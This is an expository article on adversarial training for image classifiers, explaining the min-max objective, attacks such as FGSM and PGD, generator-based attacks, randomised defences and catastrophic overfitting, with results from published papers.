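# The min-max objective of adversarial training, and what changes when a generator replaces the attack search

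## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and generators

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. It alters each training example, within some limit, so that the model does as badly as possible on it, and then fits the model to the altered version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, where a change too small to see can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, which is to choose the model weights that minimise the highest loss an allowed alteration can cause. They found the alterations with a search that starts afresh for every image and takes many small steps. A generator, which is a second neural network, can replace that search and produce the alteration in one pass.

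### Classifiers and their two gradients

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each possible label. What it returns depends on its weights, $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The last layer is usually a softmax, a function that turns arbitrary scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Training also needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on a single example, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label:

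$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, with the image held fixed. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against this gradient, using a different batch of images each time. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the same rate for each pixel value, with the weights held fixed, and an attacker moves the image along it to increase the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, computes both,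 so an attacker can use the same tools as someone training the network.

Much of the early work used two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For each image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier output that label while every pixel kept a valid value. They could not find an exact solution, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The search succeeded on every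 sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial alterations do. On MNIST, the researchers found alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, that reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%.

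*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose part of a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every value by a small amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the size of the image even though the shift in each value stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a shift of 8/255 in each raises the sum by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

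The same paper limited the attacker by the largest change to any one pixel value, and Mądry and colleagues kept that limit. With $\delta$ for the perturbation, meaning the change that the attacker adds to the image, the perturbation set is

$$S = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}$$

This set is called an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The altered image $x + \delta$ must also remain a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual method, clipping each value to its legal range, which is 0 to 255 for an 8-bit image. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The MNIST limit can be much larger because nearly every pixel is either black or white, so a person can still read the digit after the change.

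Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights $\theta$ and can compute $\nabla_x L$ directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they build a substitute network, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the target. This works because separately trained networks make some of the same mistakes. When Szegedy and colleagues tested one MNIST model on adversarial examples made for another, it misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair.

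A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for a network of the same design trained on clean images. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a white-box attack of one gradient step and 45.8% under one of twenty steps. It was 64.2% on adversarial images transferred from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on those transferred from a copy trained only on clean data. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named. Even then, it is only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under the best attack in $S$, since a better search can lower the figure.

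### From minimax statistics to adversarial training

The idea of preparing for the worst case predates neural networks. In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that a decision procedure could be chosen to minimise the maximum risk, where risk is the expected loss, according to the biography *Abraham Wald* (2008) in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences. The biography also mentions a disagreement about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald discussed the link to game theory in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) and set out the full theory in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

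Wald's book treats the decision problem as a game between two players with exactly opposed interests. Nature picks the true distribution of the data, the experimenter picks a decision rule without knowing Nature's choice, and the experimenter bears the risk. Wald acknowledged that Nature can hardly be said to want a high risk, and argued only that it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The theory fits adversarial examples better than it fit his own subject, because an opponent may really want the loss to be high.

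The first training on adversarial examples aimed to improve accuracy on clean data. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually refreshed it and mixed it into the MNIST training set. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under weight decay and about 1.3% with dropout added, both standard methods for reducing overfitting. The optimiser used to find the examples was slow, which made the procedure hard to use more widely.

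Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy removed that obstacle with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient and is fast enough to run at every weight update. They trained on the clean image and the attacked one, giving the two losses equal weight. On MNIST, this reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks, trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, still erred on 86.2% and 90.4% of such examples, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation. When an adversarial example did fool the adversarially trained network, the network's average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%. Goodfellow et al. also observed that the procedure could be read as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, or as learning to play a game.

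Two papers of November 2015 turned that observation into a min-max problem. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that earlier training methods were heuristics with no analysis showing that they produced robust classifiers. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, reached the same form from robust optimisation, a field that seeks solutions that work for every value of the data in a stated "uncertainty set". Both groups considered the attacker's maximisation too hard to solve in general, so they replaced the loss with a linear approximation around each image, for which the best perturbation can be computed in one step.

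Huang and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation (its Euclidean norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Under the most damaging of their attacks on CIFAR-10, their network reached 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for one trained on Goodfellow's mixture of clean and attacked images and 41.0% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, with a convolutional network, their method had a larger lead over Goodfellow's, 96.3% to 90.4%.

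Shaham and colleagues collected 1,712 altered CIFAR-10 images, all of which fooled an ordinary network. Their best retrained network classified 65.0% of them correctly, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.4%. This was a transfer test, because the images came from attacks on the ordinary network. The group also attacked each retrained network directly, but only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues later called such one-step evaluations unreliable, and pointed to a reported accuracy of 70% at $\epsilon = 0.7$. The attack behind that figure must have been weak, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can recover a label from that.

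### Generators that imitate and generators that attack

A generator is a network whose output is a new piece of data, such as an image or a change to an image. Its input can be random noise or an existing example. The best-known way to train one comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and goes by the abbreviation GAN. The generator $g$, with weights $\phi$, turns a noise vector $z$ into an image $g_\phi(z)$. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. The two play this game:

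$$\min_{\phi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(g_\phi(z))\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over noise vectors in the second. The discriminator is trained to make the whole expression large by outputting values near 1 on real images and near 0 on generated ones. The generator affects only the second term, and it is trained to make that term small by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

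The solution of the game shows what a GAN generator is for. Hold the generator fixed, and let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ be the densities of an image $x$ among real and generated images. The discriminator's best output at $x$ is then

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

With this substituted into the objective, the generator minimises $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. At the optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes that both players can be any function. Real networks can represent only some functions, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not carry over to them.

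In practice, training alternates between $k$ updates of the discriminator and one of the generator, because solving the inner maximisation fully at every step would take too much computation. The paper's experiments use $k = 1$. Early in training, the generator's images are poor, and the discriminator gives them probabilities so close to zero that the second term provides almost no gradient for the generator. Training the generator to maximise $\log D(g_\phi(z))$ instead avoids this problem. If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it can map many different noise vectors to the same image and lose the variety of the data.

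An attack generator is trained to raise a classifier's loss, whereas a GAN generator is trained to produce output that matches the data. In *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, Lee, Han and Lee (2017) trained a network to output a perturbation that lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label, which is equivalent to raising the cross-entropy loss, with a penalty on the perturbation's size. The paper presents the method as a use of GANs, but it borrows only the alternating updates and has no discriminator to tell real data from fake. The perturbation doesn't have to resemble anything in the data, and only the size penalty keeps the image recognisable.

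The generator also has a different role in the adversarial training game than in the GAN game. Goodfellow explained in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that such games are called minimax because their solution has a minimisation in the outer loop and a maximisation in the inner one. In a GAN, the generator minimises in the outer loop and is the model the developer wants. In adversarial training, the classifier takes that role, and an attack generator maximises in the inner loop. The attack generator's target also changes during training, because a perturbation that fools the classifier now may fail after the next update of $\theta$, whereas the real data that a GAN generator imitates stay the same.

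The literature has no common notation for classifiers, adversarial examples and generators, so the table lists the symbols used from here on next to those in the papers above.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the original papers |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | Weights of the classifier | $\theta_f$ in Lee and colleagues |
| $L$ | Loss of the classifier | $J$ in Shaham and colleagues, $\ell$ in Huang and colleagues |
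| $\delta$ | Perturbation added to the input | $r$ in Szegedy and colleagues, $\eta$ in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy |
| $S$ | Perturbation set | $\mathcal{U}$ in Shaham and colleagues, for the set of altered inputs $x + \delta$ |
| $\epsilon$ | Largest change allowed to any pixel value | $c$ in Huang and colleagues, for a limit in any chosen norm |
| $g$ | Function that the generator computes | $G$ in Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues |
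| $\phi$ | Weights of the generator | $\theta_g$ in Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues |

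## Writing down the objective

Mądry and colleagues stated adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, which appears in their paper as equation 2.1:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's part of the formula. For fixed weights $\theta$ and one labelled image, its value is the highest loss that any perturbation in $S$ can cause. The label $y$ stays the same, on the assumption that changes in $S$ are too small to alter what the image shows. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst losses over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The paper writes this average as $\rho(\theta)$, and the outer minimisation selects the weights that make it lowest.

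Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker may choose a different perturbation for every image. If the two were swapped, a single perturbation would have to work on all images, and the attacker would be much weaker. The set $S$ contains the zero perturbation, so the inner maximum is never lower than the loss on the clean image. Equation 2.1 therefore needs no separate term for clean images, unlike the objective of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, which weights the clean and adversarial losses equally.

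### Choosing the set, the loss and the data

The perturbation set should contain the changes that preserve an image's meaning. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a convenient approximation, and Mądry and colleagues named better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future work. For the CIFAR datasets, the usual limit is about 8/255 per pixel value. An alternative is to limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, for which *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives typical limits of 0.4 to 0.8.

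A larger set $S$ protects against more attacks but makes the problem harder and eventually impossible. If two images with different labels are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point in between, where any answer is wrong for one of them. The choice of $S$ also affects what the network learns. In the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, only 3 of the 32 first-layer filters were active, and each compared pixels with a threshold. A shift of at most $\epsilon$ can't push a dark enough pixel over that threshold.

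Users care about the classification error, a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and cannot guide an optimiser. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute, or surrogate.

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, so the average is taken over a finite training set, and a low value there may not carry over to new images. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network against projected gradient descent (PGD). This search repeatedly steps uphill on the loss and returns to $S$ after each step. Robust accuracy on test images fell from 46.7% at the best point of training to 39.9% at the end. This decline is called robust overfitting, and the usual remedy is to stop training early, at a point chosen using held-out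 data.

### What a small value guarantees

If a classifier gives the correct label a probability above one half, no other label can have a higher one, so the answer is right. The probability is above one half whenever the cross-entropy loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69. So if the true inner maximum for an image is below $\log 2$, no perturbation in $S$ can make the classifier get that image wrong, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

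A similar bound holds on average. Every image that an attacker can get misclassified contributes at least $\log 2$ to the average, so

$$\Pr\left[\text{some } \delta \in S \text{ causes an error}\right] \le \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\log 2}$$

With $\rho(\theta) = 0.07$, for example, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of images.

Solving the problem does not by itself make $\rho(\theta)$ small. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3 under every attack, so the bound is above 1 and useless. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify unperturbed images. Larger networks reached lower values of the objective.

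The guarantee also covers only perturbations in $S$. The MNIST network trained at $\epsilon = 0.3$ kept its accuracy under PGD up to that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply at slightly larger perturbations. A small $\rho(\theta)$ for an $\ell_\infty$ ball is no evidence of robustness to rotation or any other change outside the ball.

The bound holds only for the true maximum of the loss, which is the hardest condition to meet. Any practical search returns some perturbation $\hat\delta$ whose loss is at most the maximum, so a low loss at $\hat\delta$ can mean either a robust classifier or a poor search. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples alone. Its accuracy was 90.3% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM, and 0.0% under PGD with seven steps. When a generator does the searching, a low loss is ambiguous for the same reason.

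### Who moves first

In equation 2.1, the defender commits to $\theta$ first, and the attacker then chooses $\delta$ knowing $\theta$. *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) describes this as a leader-follower game. This order suits a white-box attack on a model that is already deployed. If the attacker commits first and the defender chooses weights in response, the problem becomes max-min.

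A small example shows how much the order can matter. The defender has two classifiers, the attacker has two perturbations, and each entry is the loss for one classifier and one perturbation.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Classifier 2** | 0 | 1 |

If the defender moves first, the attacker can always choose an entry of 1, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender can always choose an entry of 0, so the max-min value is 0.

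Moving second is never a disadvantage. Write $f(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss. For any particular $\theta'$ and $\delta'$,

$$\min_\theta f(\theta, \delta') \;\le\; f(\theta', \delta') \;\le\; \max_\delta f(\theta', \delta)$$

The left side does not depend on $\theta'$ and the right side does not depend on $\delta'$. The inequality therefore still holds for the $\delta'$ that makes the left side largest and the $\theta'$ that makes the right side smallest:

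$$\max_\delta \min_\theta f(\theta, \delta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\delta f(\theta, \delta)$$

A saddle point is a pair $(\theta^*, \delta^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing alone, and it can exist only if the two values are equal. The table has no saddle point, because the defender gains by switching wherever the loss is 1 and the attacker gains by switching wherever it is 0. Mądry and colleagues call equation 2.1 a saddle point problem, but the equation makes sense even if no saddle point exists.

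Hamm and Mehra produced something close to this cycle on MNIST. They attacked a classifier with FGSM, retrained it on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and repeated both steps for 80 rounds. At a pixel shift of 0.2 (on a scale from −1 to 1), the first retrained classifier had an error of 1.1% on test images from the first round's attack and 81.6% under a fresh attack. The second had an error of 1.0% under the second round's attack, but 90.4% under the first round's. Even after 80 rounds, a fresh attack still caused an error of 13.1%. Retraining on a fixed set of attacked images lets the defender move second, and so does testing on images from that same attack, so a fair test has to let the attacker respond to the finished classifier.

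### Randomised classifiers

The defender in the table can do better by flipping a fair coin to choose between the classifiers, as long as the attacker has to act before seeing the result. Either perturbation then causes an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1. An attacker who has to move first can also flip a coin to guarantee an expected loss of 0.5. When both players randomise this way, the order of play no longer matters, and the pair of strategies is a mixed equilibrium.

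Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the two orders give the same value for a wide range of losses once both sides can randomise. They illustrate the benefit of randomising with points on a line. Half of the data are at 0 with one label, a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with the other label, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. Each of two simple classifiers misclassifies every point under attack. Choosing between them by coin flip reduces the error to 3/4, because the attacker must move a point at 0 either left, which fools only one classifier, or right, which fools only the other.

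Randomising helped in this example because the defender had only two classifiers to choose from. A classifier that always gives the label of the points at 0 is wrong on only half of the data, whatever the attacker does, so a defender who could choose it would not need to randomise. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, prove that when there are two classes and every measurable function is available as a classifier, min-max equals max-min for the classification error without the defender randomising.

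Real networks are a restricted family, so this does not settle the question in practice. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) calculates exactly how far a mixture's error under attack falls below the average error of its members. For each image, the reduction is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool together. In the table this difference is 1 − 1/2. The total reduction is the average of these differences over the data. In one of the paper's examples, the best linear classifier has an error of 1/3 under attack, and an even mixture of two has an error of 1/4. With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture, though it may lie outside the original family. If the mixture is a random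 choice among several networks, that classifier can be a weighted vote of the same networks.

With more than two classes, randomising can help even when the defender may use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, place five equally likely points in a ring, each with its own label, so that the attacker can make any point coincide with either of its neighbours but can never bring three together. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, because protecting one leaves both its neighbours open to attack, so its error is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can assign probability 1/2 to each of the two labels where neighbours overlap, which lowers the error to 1/2. In other constructions in the paper, the advantage of randomising approaches 1/2, with a deterministic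 error near 1 and a randomised error near 1/2.

Measured gains from randomising the classifier vary a lot on images. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* divides the practical methods into those that inject noise and those that build a mixed strategy. Pinot and colleagues used a mixture and reported an accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 0.42 for standard adversarial training. Their theory assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for each change, and they proved that no equilibrium then exists between deterministic players. Meunier and colleagues gained only a little over one percentage point, and a mixture of two networks took about four times as long to train as one. Attacks on randomised classifiers are harder to design well, so the larger gain may be partly due to a weaker attack.

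These results also measure the expected error of a single attempt. If an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and each attempt succeeds half the time, four attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one error.

### When the two sides have different objectives

Equation 2.1 describes a zero-sum problem, since the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. In a bilevel problem the attacker may maximise some other function $G$:

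$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)\right] \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \, G(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

When $G = L$, this reduces to equation 2.1. Lee and colleagues' generator had its own objective in this sense, because it balanced the damage to the classifier against a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training should be formulated as a bilevel problem from the start. The defender can safely minimise cross-entropy because it is an upper bound on the error (up to the factor $\log 2$), so lowering it also limits the error. But maximising cross-entropy is not a reliable goal for the attacker, because raising an upper bound need not raise the error.

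In a ten-class example adapted from theirs, one perturbation leaves the correct label with a probability of 0.11, one wrong label with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second perturbation leaves the correct label with 0.49 and one wrong label with 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

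Their alternative for $G$ is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label exceeds the correct one, measured on the network's scores before the softmax. A positive margin means a wrong answer, so if the largest margin over $S$ is zero or below, no perturbation in $S$ gives a wrong label a higher score than the correct one. The attack, called BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin.

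They trained CIFAR-10 networks with BETA, PGD, and two later variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, using ten search steps for each. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks they tried, for both the best and the last checkpoint.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
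| PGD | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

Training with BETA nearly eliminated robust overfitting and gave the best clean accuracy, but with early stopping its robust accuracy was about the same as that of the other methods. BETA also runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 while PGD runs one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of the extra searches.

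BETA's results as a test of networks support part of the criticism. On the best checkpoints of networks trained by other methods, it lowered accuracy two to four points further than PGD on cross-entropy did with the same number of steps. The size of the effect depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues had already tried a margin-based loss on their own CIFAR-10 network, and it left accuracy at 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for cross-entropy. BETA was also no stronger than the best existing attacks. On nine leading robust models, it came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but APGD-T, which also targets one wrong label at a time, did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model.

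A true maximum of the surrogate loss below $\log 2$ still rules out every error in $S$, so the claim that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" goes too far. In the ten-class example the maximum is 2.21, so the bound never certified that image as safe. The example does show that the bound can be loose and that an attack on cross-entropy can miss errors that exist. The bilevel form has a tighter bound, because the loss at the perturbation with the largest margin can't exceed the maximum loss, but it also depends on an exact search.

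Frank and Niles-Weed attribute the problem to the choice of loss. They call a loss adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case average toward the minimum always drives the worst-case error toward its minimum too. No convex loss has this property, including two-class cross-entropy. Suppose both classes have the same distribution over a small region, and the attacker can move any point anywhere within it. A constant answer is wrong half the time, which is the best possible. Now suppose a classifier's score is slightly positive at the centre and slightly negative everywhere else. The attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign, so the error is 100%. Yet every score is close to zero, so the cross-entropy is close to its lowest possible value, $\log 2$.

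Some non-convex losses do have the property, even when both players share them. One example is $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - \alpha/c))$, where $\alpha$ is the score in favour of the correct label and $c$ is a positive constant. This loss equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls to 0 once the correct label leads by $c$. A zero-sum objective can therefore be sound with a suitable loss, at least for two classes and a classifier that can be any measurable function. But this loss is constant on wrong answers, so its gradient is zero on the examples that the classifier most needs to correct.

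## Solving the objective with projected gradient search

Most adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both the attack and the weight update, because its gradient stays informative when the model is wrong. For each batch of images, an attack first searches for damaging perturbations (the inner step), then the optimiser updates the weights once on the attacked images (the outer step). Both steps are approximations, and most of the known failures of adversarial training come from one or the other.

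### The inner step

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the image and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attack has three steps:

1. Compute the loss on the clean image and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
2. Add $\epsilon$ to each pixel value with a positive gradient, and subtract $\epsilon$ from each one with a negative gradient.
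3. Clip the image to its legal range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(\delta^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_S$ returns the perturbation to the nearest point of $S$. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The search runs as follows:

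1. Choose a random starting perturbation in $S$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$ along the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip the changes to $S$ and the image to its legal range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken $k$ steps, and return the last perturbation.

An attacker with more time can restart the search from several random points and keep the most damaging result. The "descent" in "projected gradient descent" refers to the negative of the loss, since the attack climbs the loss itself. Cevher (2023) points out in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that the name is also loose because the textbook method moves along the gradient, while the attack uses only its sign. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose.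 Each step changes every pixel value by $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size.

An example with a single pixel value shows why several steps can beat one. Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1 changes the loss by $\delta - \delta^2$. The gradient is $1 - 2\delta$, which equals 1 at the clean image. FGSM therefore jumps to $\delta = 1$, using its whole budget without raising the loss, since $1 - 1 = 0$. PGD with steps of 0.25, starting from the clean image, moves to 0.25 for a gain of 0.1875 and then to 0.5 for a gain of 0.25. The gradient there is zero, so the search stops, and this point is the maximum. If the curve had a second, lower peak, PGD could stop there instead.

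### Evidence that the search is good enough

The loss of a neural network can have many peaks inside $S$, which is why the groups that wrote down the min-max problem in 2015 settled for a linear approximation. To test how much the peaks matter, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from many random starting points around the same image. From each start, the loss rose steadily, levelled off after a few steps and ended at a similar value. For a few images, they repeated the search from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

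The searches ended at different perturbations. Any two end points were about as far apart as expected for two random points in the ball, and the angle between them was close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between them but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has many separate perturbations whose loss is at or near the maximum.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that a network robust to projected gradient descent (PGD) is robust to every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. The paper compares this to cryptography, which defines security against opponents with limited computing power. A perturbation generator that learns from input gradients is also a first-order attack. If the conjecture is right, such a generator may find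 damaging perturbations faster than PGD, but it shouldn't find much more damaging ones.

An isolated perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist, as the group acknowledged, and even 100,000 starting points sample very little of a space with 3,072 dimensions. The clustering shows that gradient search rarely finds a higher loss, but it doesn't show that none exists. The conjecture is also limited to the loss that PGD maximizes, and an attacker can maximize a different one, such as the margin that BETA uses.

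One search can miss errors even when every start reaches a similar loss, because a small difference in loss matters when an image is close to the boundary between a right and a wrong answer. Against the group's robust MNIST network, a single search of 40 steps left accuracy at 93.2%, while 20 searches of the same length lowered it to 90.4%. So on nearly 3% of the test images, the single search missed an error that a search from another starting point found.

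### Why training on one-step attacks fails

FGSM needs only one gradient, so training on it takes less compute than training on PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that this is reasonable when $\epsilon$ is small, because the loss is then often close to linear across $S$ and FGSM finds perturbations close to PGD's. At larger $\epsilon$ it fails badly, and their CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM resisted FGSM but not PGD.

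Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen an early sign of this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which they attributed to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the correct label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

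Mądry and colleagues blamed label leaking for the failure of their FGSM-trained network, but it can't be the whole explanation. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a one-step attack that doesn't need the correct label, because it pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. At a limit of 8/255, this network's accuracy was 74.5% under the one-step attack but 3.0% under the iterative version, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network under the iterative version. Training had therefore made the network resist the one-step attack but barely improved its resistance to the iterative one, even though no label had leaked.

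The usual name for this failure is now catastrophic overfitting, which comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of FGSM and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, at a limit of 8/255:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
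| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The attacks in the first and last rows both place the perturbation on the boundary of the ball, where pixel values have changed by the full $\epsilon$. The network therefore never trains on smaller changes, and Wong and colleagues suggest that it overfits to this restricted set. A random start followed by a moderate step changes some pixel values by less than $\epsilon$, which was enough to prevent the collapse in this experiment.

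Catastrophic overfitting is sudden. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saw its accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). He then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero, meaning the two directions were no longer aligned.

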